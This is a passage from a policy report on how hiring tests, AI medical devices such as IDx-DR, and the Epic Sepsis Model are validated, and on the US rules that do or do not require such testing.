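The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal civil service hiring, acted first. Its interim rule removing references to the Guidelines took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM says that federal hiring practices must still be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. Federal agencies therefore still have a general duty, but no longer have the detailed instructions for meeting it.

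The EEOC is withdrawing its own copy of the Guidelines in two parts. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the validation standards through a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, without first inviting public comment. A separate proposal, which is open to public comment, would end the record-keeping requirements. The commission has since sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the commission as close to withdrawing the Guidelines. The commission says its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply them. But the Labor Department's copy has already lost much of its purpose, because the department used it to police federal contractors under an executive order that has since been revoked.

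The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), whose members design and validate hiring tests, wants to keep the Guidelines or replace them with a modern version. SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), a brief for policymakers, argues that without them "merit" can mean whatever an individual manager wants. An administration that wants hiring on merit should therefore want employers to show that their tests identify merit. SIOP's *Recent Statements* holds AI tools to the same scrutiny as traditional tests.

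The argument about merit is persuasive, though it comes from a profession that sells validation studies. SIOP's economic case is weaker. SIOP says validated selection can raise productivity by 20 to 50%, but that gain would come from good tests, which employers can validate without federal guidelines. The brief does not address the constitutional argument because SIOP published it six months before the Justice Department's opinion.

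Psychologists have criticised the Guidelines too, and in 2011 McDaniel, Kepes and Banks called them "inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice". One long-standing objection is that they require separate evidence for each job, although pooled research suggests that some tests predict performance across many jobs. *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection* (2015), a reply to the three critics, attributes the problem to the psychological profession and argues that revising the Guidelines would probably not solve it.

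### What employers still have to prove

*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) points out that neither the opinion nor the rescission changes Title VII, and that rejected applicants can still sue. Congress wrote the procedure for these suits into the statute in 1991. An applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

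The statute doesn't specify what proof of job-relatedness requires. The Guidelines gave employers a method that courts had long accepted, but according to National Law Review, it is an open question whether judges will keep using it after the rescission. Supreme Court precedent supports looking closely at validation studies. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court rejected a study partly because it covered experienced white workers, while the company was testing applicants who were younger, less experienced and often not white. That decision predates the Guidelines and remains precedent after their rescission unless the Court overrules it.

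Buying a tool from a vendor does not shift this burden to the vendor. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns that plaintiffs will generally sue the employer that used an AI tool, and that employers may struggle to explain how a "black box" ranks their applicants. It also notes that some states prohibit AI tools with a disparate impact unless the employer can show business necessity. An employer that stops validating its tools may save money at first but have no evidence for its defence if it is sued.

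Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise employers to keep their validation records and to analyse their hiring data under attorney-client privilege, which lets them keep the results confidential. Under the Guidelines, an agency could ask to see that evidence. An employer that follows the advice may know that its screening tool doesn't predict performance without its applicants or regulators knowing.

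## Medical devices that use AI

Unlike an employer with a hiring test, a company that makes a medical device in the United States has to validate it before the first sale, even if it works equally well across groups. Two sets of federal rules apply. The quality rules require the company to validate the device's design and keep records of the work. The market rules require the company to get permission from FDA, unless its software falls under an exemption for some clinical decision tools. FDA decides how much evidence is enough.

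### A private standard becomes the rule

FDA's first quality rules for devices, from 1978, governed manufacturing but not design, so a company could comply even if its product was badly designed. Congress gave the agency power to regulate design in 1990, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls. FDA used that power in a 1996 rule, according to the 2024 notice that replaced it, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*.

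The 1996 rule, whose final version is reproduced in eCFR's *Quality System Regulation* (2024), defined design validation as establishing by objective evidence that "device specifications conform with user needs and intended use(s)". A company therefore had to check the specification itself, as well as whether the device met it.

That definition stopped applying on 2 February 2026. Under eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), manufacturers now take their definitions from ISO 9000 and most of their duties from ISO 13485. Makers of moderate-risk and high-risk devices (classes II and III), and of low-risk devices that run on software, must comply with clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 on design and development, which covers validation in subclause 7.3.7. If a company breaks the clause, its device counts as "adulterated", and FDA can act against the device and the people responsible.

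Clause 7.3.7 therefore has the force of federal law, although a private organisation in Geneva wrote it and the Code of Federal Regulations does not print it. Anyone who wants to read it can inspect a copy at FDA or the National Archives, or get one from ISO. Clerkin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of 21 CFR Part 820 to ISO 13485:2016*, went through the old rule and the standard side by side. The main differences on design validation are these:

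| | Rule until February 2026 | ISO 13485, clause 7.3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The specifications match user needs and intended uses | The product can meet the requirements for its intended use |
| Acceptance criteria | Not mentioned | Required in a written plan |
| Sample size | Not mentioned | The plan gives reasons for it, where appropriate |
| Clinical evaluation | Not mentioned | Required as far as other regulations call for it |
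| Connected devices | Not mentioned | The company must validate the product while it is connected |
| Software validation and risk analysis | Named as part of the work | Not named in this clause |

The last row matters less than it seems to, because the standard counts software as a product and builds risk management into its other clauses. FDA considers the old and new requirements, taken as a whole, "substantially similar". Clerkin and colleagues, one of whom worked at FDA, thought companies would have to do a moderate amount of work to add validation plans. They wrote that the clinical evaluation was new on paper but no different from what companies already did for their FDA submissions.

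The written plan with acceptance criteria is useful because it makes a device maker decide beforehand what result would count as a pass. California's counties can measure a pretrial tool and publish whatever they find. However, the device maker chooses the pass mark. The maker of a cancer detector could set it at 60% of cancers found, and because clause 7.3.7 sets no minimum, an FDA inspector would have to argue that 60% didn't suit the intended use. The FDA's review before sale is a stronger check on a low pass mark.

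### Three ways onto the market

A company can get a device onto the US market by three main routes. In the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, so the company has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices.

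Nearly all AI devices take the first route. Of the 1,430 devices on FDA's list of AI devices through 2025, 1,376 (96%) came through 510(k), according to a July 2026 study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

### The trial of IDx-DR

FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in 2018. The software detects diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. It is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined on schedule. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph a patient's eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. No clinician reads the images, so nobody at the practice can catch a mistake.

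*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. FDA commented on the design and endpoints before the study began. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices across the country enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators were practice staff who had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. The study therefore tested the product with the patients, operators and setting for which IDx would sell it, and the use FDA later authorised matches the enrolment criteria almost exactly.

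To determine who had the disease, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. The photographers also scanned the retina in cross-section to look for swelling. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end.

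The plan required IDx-DR to pass on both sensitivity and specificity:

| | Value the trial had to rule out | Value assumed in planning | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

IDx-DR passed, but its margin is easy to overstate. Abràmoff and colleagues also call 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity "superiority endpoints" and report that the system exceeded them. Measured sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the true figure could well be below 85%. The trial did show that sensitivity is above 75%. The specificity interval lies entirely above 82.5%. The paper attributes the 85% and 82.5% figures partly to regulatory requirements, so FDA may also have wanted the measured results to reach them.

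Of the 819 people with analysable results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software caught 173 of them and missed 25. It caught 37 of the 38 whose sight was at immediate risk. It wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621 people. So 73% of the people it flagged had more than mild disease, but that figure depends on who was in the trial. Midway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poor blood-sugar control to get enough cases. Among the 500 people enrolled in the ordinary way, 19% had more than mild disease. At that rate, about 69% of the people flagged would have it, and in a practice where 10% of patients had it, only about half would. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, who would find nothing to treat.

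Testing in real practices made a large difference to the result. An almost identical version of the software had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop of ten percentage points:

- In the laboratory, the experts had judged the same limited images that the software saw, whereas in the trial they had better ones.
- Novices, not professional photographers, took the pictures for the software.
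- The trial included people as they came, while laboratory collections tend to contain clearer cases.

All three apply to many other medical AI products whose makers test them only on stored images.

The trial's weakest point is that 73 people completed it without a usable result. Expert grading was incomplete for 40 of them. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, and it would still have passed. The software rejected the photographs of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed gives a sensitivity of 83%.

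Nearly half of these 73 people had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the people analysed. About 47% were Black, compared with 28%. The researchers reported no significant difference by race, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide between groups of these sizes. Among the people analysed, they found no effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but with 198 cases they could have detected only a large one.

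IDx paid for the trial, and Michael Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. The locked software, masked readers and analysis plan fixed in advance left the company little room to influence the result.

The trial measured agreement with expert readers, not whether fewer patients lost their sight. That is a reasonable substitute for diabetic retinopathy because there is plenty of evidence that detecting it early helps prevent vision loss. Abràmoff and colleagues say the same is not yet true of glaucoma or macular degeneration, so equal accuracy would be weaker evidence that a glaucoma detector protects patients' sight.

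### Clearance by similarity

FDA's decision on IDx-DR created a new category, the "retinal diagnostic software device" (*De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, 2018). Later products of this type could then go through 510(k) by comparison with it. One of the first was a new version of IDx-DR itself, which changed the way operators work with the software and which FDA cleared in June 2021. According to Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), the new evidence included a usability study in which untrained operators took good enough pictures, and the company referred back to the 2018 trial for clinical data. A switch to a cheaper handheld camera, which gives less contrast and photographs a smaller part of the retina, was a bigger change. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a new trial of the adapted software with 626 participants.

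The similarity route worked well here, because the evidence grew with the size of the change and the chain began with a good trial. But a 510(k) application doesn't have to rest on such a trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that clearance does not require prospective testing, meaning a study that enrols people and then tests the device on them. FDA may ask for clinical data, and its rules demand them for some types of device, but a company can often rely on stored images or on technical comparison with the predicate. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of AI devices in orthopaedics had no reported clinical testing, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis of existing records or images, and 8.6% had a formal trial.

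Comparison with a predicate can also let quality decline gradually. Suppose FDA accepts a device that finds 87% of cases as equivalent to one that finds 90%. The maker of a third device that finds 84% can then compare it with the second. Each drop is only three percentage points, but the third device misses 16 of every 100 cases, while the first missed 10.

The most recent count of the evidence is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). They searched for registered trials and publications on every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and could link 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. For three devices (0.2%), the trial's main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. They found a registered trial for three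 of the 1,059 radiology devices.

The paper's title makes the situation sound worse than it is. The researchers found trials through registration numbers in FDA's public summaries, so they missed any trial that a summary did not mention, and they did not count tests on stored scans. They also classed diagnostic accuracy as a substitute outcome, so even IDx-DR's trial did not count as a test of patient outcomes. Of the 34 trials they found, 28 measured accuracy or another substitute. They acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove that FDA's oversight was poor, because the agency can see evidence it does not publish.

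Other researchers used broader definitions. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and found that 505 reported a clinical performance study, 218 had none, and 180 gave no information. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model read 1,227 of FDA's public summaries. The model's answers about clinical testing agreed with those of human readers about 81% of the time, so its figures are approximate. Together, the three studies give a rough picture of the public evidence:

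| Evidence on the public record | Share of AI devices | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Any clinical study, including tests on stored data | 54% to 56% | Li and colleagues; Ren and colleagues |
| A prospective study | About 10% | Li and colleagues |
| A registered trial | 2.5% | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
| A trial of patient outcomes | 0.2% | Abulibdeh and colleagues |

Whether a test on stored data is good enough depends on the device. For software that measures the volume of a heart chamber on a scan, a hospital may learn most of what it needs to know from a few hundred old scans with careful manual measurements. But such a test would have overstated the sensitivity of IDx-DR by about ten percentage points, because a novice's photography affects its answer. Li and colleagues found that the share of prospective studies has stayed near 10% throughout, but the share of summaries that mention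 testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, which is progress on external validation.

A hospital usually can't tell from a device's public summary whether the device was tested on patients like its own. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* examined the summaries of 691 devices that FDA had authorised by 2023. Only 31 (4.5%) described the participants' demographic characteristics, and 127 (18.4%) gave the number of sites.

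 Of the 368 summaries in which *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a study design, six cited a randomised trial.

AI devices with less clinical evidence may be more likely to be recalled. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 7.2% of those that gave no information, compared with 2.6% of those with a study. But there were only 43 recalls, and the link weakened once the researchers allowed for other differences between devices. Missing information was associated with a recall rate about 1.4 times as high, with a plausible range from slightly lower to 3.5 times as high. The difference was larger for products that included hardware, which had a recall rate about 4.5 times that of software alone. Recalls are also a poor measure of diagnostic errors, because a program that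 misses one tumour in five may never prompt a complaint.

European law requires clinical evidence more directly. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, every manufacturer must gather and assess clinical data on the device for its intended purpose, and keep this clinical evaluation up to date while the device is on the market. The data may come from the company's own study, published research or an equivalent device. To rely on another device, the company must show that the two are technically, biologically and clinically alike, and that it has enough access to the other device's data, which a competitor is unlikely to hand over. Implants and class III devices generally need a clinical investigation of their own. For other devices, a company can argue that clinical data would not be appropriate and rely on laboratory testing, so every manufacturer must address clinical evidence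 in its file, but some do so without a trial. The regulation sets no general acceptance threshold. Except for the lowest-risk devices, the reviewer is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products, rather than a public agency like FDA.

### A draft on test data

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which tells companies not to use "validation" to mean tuning, also proposes fuller advice on evidence. It recommends test data that are independent of the development data, come from multiple sites, and represent the patients and settings for which the device is intended. It also recommends that companies report results by patient group, such as sex, age, race and severity of disease, and by site and type of equipment. These breakdowns would show before sale if a device worked well overall but poorly with one manufacturer's scanner.

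The draft was still not final in July 2026, when FDA's page for it was labeled "Draft" and "Not for implementation". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for lower-priority documents. The same agenda lists guidance on the use of clinical data in 510(k) applications as "under construction", with no date. Even a final version of the draft would not bind companies. Reviewers can already ask for the same breakdowns in individual cases, but outsiders have little way to tell from the public summaries how often they do.

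### Changes agreed in advance

A trial validates one version of a device. IDx-DR's makers locked the software for the trial, but developers often want to retrain AI products on new data. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to FDA. A company that expects months of paperwork for each update may leave a device as it is, even if newer data would improve it.

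In 2022 Congress allowed FDA to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) reports that the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, replacing a 2023 draft. FDA issued the current version on 18 August 2025. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application, whichever of the three routes the company takes.

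The modification protocol does most of the work. It covers how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. Suppose the maker of an eye-disease detector plans to retrain it once a year and to add a second camera. Its protocol might commit it to these steps:

1. Collect new photographs from practices that use each camera, and set some of them aside where the developers cannot use them for training.
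2. Retrain only the part of the model that combines signs of disease into a result.
3. Test the old and new versions on the photographs set aside. The new version passes if its sensitivity is shown to be above 80% and its specificity above 80%, and if it does no worse than the old version on either camera.
4. Release the update with revised instructions, tell the practices what has changed, and return to the old version if complaints or error rates rise.

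The company can release the new version without asking FDA again if it passes, and keeps the old version if it fails. The company generally needs a new submission to make a significant change that the plan does not describe, or to loosen the plan, for example by lowering the 80% pass mark after a disappointing result. A plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to add glaucoma detection.

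The acceptance threshold in such a plan is firmer than the one in clause 7.3.7, because FDA has seen it before the company knows any results. But if the company retrains ten versions, tests them all on the same photographs and releases whichever passes, that version will still look better than it is, like the best of the twenty falls tools. The company needs new test photographs or a limit on the number of attempts.

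Few companies have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. A modification protocol was reported for 83% of those plans and an impact assessment for 72%. The other plans may also include them, since FDA's guidance treats both as basic parts of a plan and the public documents contain little detail. Dabek and colleagues found no sign that inexperienced manufacturers had more difficulty getting a plan authorised, and could not say why so few companies had used one.

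A plan can also provide for local changes, such as adjusting a device's cut-off to one hospital's patients. The manufacturer could then recalibrate the device for a population in which the disease is rarer and check the result on that hospital's data. But the manufacturer decides whether to include such changes in the plan. The quality rules apply to manufacturers, so a practice that buys an eye-disease detector has no duty under them to find out how often its flags are right.

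## A sepsis warning model in hospitals that did not build it

Hospitals that buy prediction software are in much the same position as that practice. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and about one in three people who die in a US hospital have it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to mistake for something else. Epic Systems, the largest seller of electronic health records to US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. It calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes.

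### The Michigan test

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, used the model, and researchers there compared its scores with what happened to patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

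With alerts set at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%). Only 843 of them involved sepsis, so a doctor would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to most of the 843 patients it caught, so it was less useful than that count suggests. It caught 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

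Epic replied, in a response partly reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model is meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital does before it goes live. The 183 patients are the best test of the first point, and they are few for so many alerts. The second point depends on what "tuning" means. Choosing a different cut-off would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which is poor. Refitting the model to a hospital's own records could improve how well it ranks patients by risk, and Epic built that option into the next version.

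### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients before using it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the first large independent check. It covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems just after each switched versions.

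| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic referral centre | One academic referral centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One hospital serving many poor patients |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC, version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

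Version 2 did better than version 1 on the same patients at every site and every cut-off. Version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The 2021 result is therefore out of date for hospitals that have switched. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

The figures also show that one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's. Michigan and Emory each miss 40% of cases at their own cut-offs, but Michigan would miss more if it used Emory's cut-off of 37. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients first, so the study does not show how it performs in a hospital that skips this step.

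The AUCs also leave out some patients. Epic advises against using early scores for patients who have no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

### Why the results differed

Version 1 has been tested many more times, with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Part of that spread comes from differences between the patients and part from how researchers counted.

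Patient mix matters because some sepsis is harder to predict. People who arrive at the emergency department already infected tend to show a recognisable pattern, while someone who develops sepsis two weeks after a transplant may have had abnormal test results all along. Version 2 did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same effect for version 1, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The falls tool's flags became less reliable when it moved to a ward with fewer cases, but the sepsis tool had more difficulty where cases were more common, because those hospitals also had sicker patients.

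The definition of sepsis was the main point of dispute in 2021. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and dropped alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic had measured the wrong thing, which is a problem of construct validity, but did not accuse it of miscalculating.

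How a test treats timing can change the result a great deal. A patient who stays ten days gets about 960 scores. One method takes the highest score before sepsis begins and checks whether it crossed the cut-off, so an alert on the first day counts as a success even if sepsis starts on the ninth. Another judges each score by whether sepsis follows within a few hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know. At Michigan, version 2's AUC was 0.82 by the first method and 0.75 by the second with a four-hour limit. A vendor can truthfully report the 0.82 to a hospital that cares about how well the model predicts sepsis within hours. With the four-hour limit, staff would have to check 69 alerts at Michigan, or 24 at Emory, to find one patient about to develop sepsis.

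Treatment also distorts the evidence. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, and a warning at that point adds little, however accurate it is. *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's AUC at Michigan dropped from 0.62 to 0.47 once scores produced after clinicians had recognised the illness were excluded.

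Alerts can also change the outcome itself, which can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. If staff prevent organ damage in 10 of those 30 by giving early antibiotics, the records show only 20 cases among the 100 flags, and the model looks worse. Alerts can also add cases to the records. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as infected only if staff take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do this for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the records show a case of sepsis that the model seems to have predicted.

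Wong and colleagues looked for this and found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch between versions. That is reassuring about the switch itself, but all four sites had already been using version 1 alerts for some time, so the earlier rates were not free of the alerts' influence either.

### Who had to check

No federal rule required Michigan Medicine to run its test in 2021. Four sources have since issued rules or guidance that touch on such testing, and the strictest of these applies to the software's maker.

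In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from FDA's control. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
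3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers the professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

FDA lists an alert that detects sepsis from a patient's records as an example of software that remains a device. In its view, someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can escape FDA's requirements, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

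FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The agency's commissioner presented the revision as cutting regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental change. So on FDA's reading, the maker of a sepsis alert must give the agency evidence before selling it, like the maker of any other device. At least one company, Prenosis, has done so, and FDA authorised its Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route in 2024. But hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first model without FDA review. The guidance does not bind Epic, and it does not require hospitals to test anything.

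The second source is the federal certification programme for health records software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the programme. From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, which ONC called "source attributes" or an AI "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them the tool's intended use and population, its training data, how its makers validated it, how well it performs, how they would maintain it, its fairness, and its results on a hospital's own data.

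This required developers to disclose information but not to test their tools. If nobody had tested a tool on outside or local data, the developer could state that the information was unavailable. Even so, a hospital in Texas would have learned from such an entry that it had no evidence about patients like its own.

ONC is now ending the requirement. Its December 2025 proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports the agency's argument that nobody had demonstrated the clinical usefulness of the model cards. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in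 Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

ONC's argument has some force, since a label helps patients only if someone at the hospital reads and acts on it. But the agency proposed dropping the cards before they had been mandatory for a full year, which left little time to show that they were useful. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label in a letter to the agency. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts with vendors, though small hospitals have less power to insist. Makers of less urgent tools, such as readmission scores, still have a reason to disclose, because FDA recommends a plain-language account of development and validation for software that relies on the exemption. A sepsis alert can't qualify for the exemption, so Epic doesn't have that reason to publish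 an account.

The third source, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, does bind hospitals. It bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 rule, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its "patient care decision support tools" use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. These duties have applied since 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left these duties in place.

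The civil-rights rule does not require a tool to work, so a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group would raise no problem under it. The duty to look for risky inputs also does not cover a model that contains none of the listed characteristics but still performs worse for one group, although the general ban on discrimination would apply. In judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, the department considers its size and resources and what the developer told it about possible discrimination. Once the model cards are gone, hospitals will hear less from developers, which may make it easier for them to show that their efforts were reasonable. In the 2026 study, the model's accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and the researchers found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity made a further difference.

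The fourth source is the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 it issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance recommends that a hospital ask vendors how they tested a tool, check the tool in its own setting and keep monitoring it, with more effort for tools that more directly affect decisions about patients. It sets no pass mark or timetable. It is also voluntary, so a hospital that ignores it keeps its accreditation. The two bodies said more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

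A hospital can therefore run a sepsis model for years without ever comparing its alerts with patients' outcomes, and break none of these rules if it has dealt with the discrimination risk. Many hospitals test their models anyway. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that sold them their health record system. Of those, 61% said they had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals were more likely to check if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models.

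ONC's figures from the 2024 round are higher, with about four in five users reporting some check of accuracy. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital may be able to answer yes after testing one model once. The figures are still better than the legal requirements would lead one to expect. The hospitals least likely to test are also the least able to notice a problem some other way.

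### Testing in every hospital, again and again

Youssef and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They argue that a good result at one hospital is a poor guide to the next, and that even a good local result goes out of date as patients, equipment and treatments change. They therefore recommend that each hospital test a model on its own patients before relying on it, and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Van Calster and colleagues, made a related point earlier that year.

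For a sepsis model, the process might go like this:

1. The hospital runs the model silently for several months, storing scores without showing them to staff.
2. Clinicians and analysts agree on a definition of sepsis and review a sample of records to find out who had it.
3. They calculate how many cases the model caught before treatment began and how many false alarms it would have raised, and choose a cut-off.
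4. After the model goes live, they repeat the check on a schedule, and also after a software update or a change in laboratory equipment.

The results from version 2 support the idea. A hospital choosing a model in 2026 could read that its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 at four large health systems, with cut-offs between 14 and 37, and still not know what cut-off to use. Published tests also cover few sites. According to TechTarget, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, searched for every external validation of Epic's prediction tools from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies from 34 sites.

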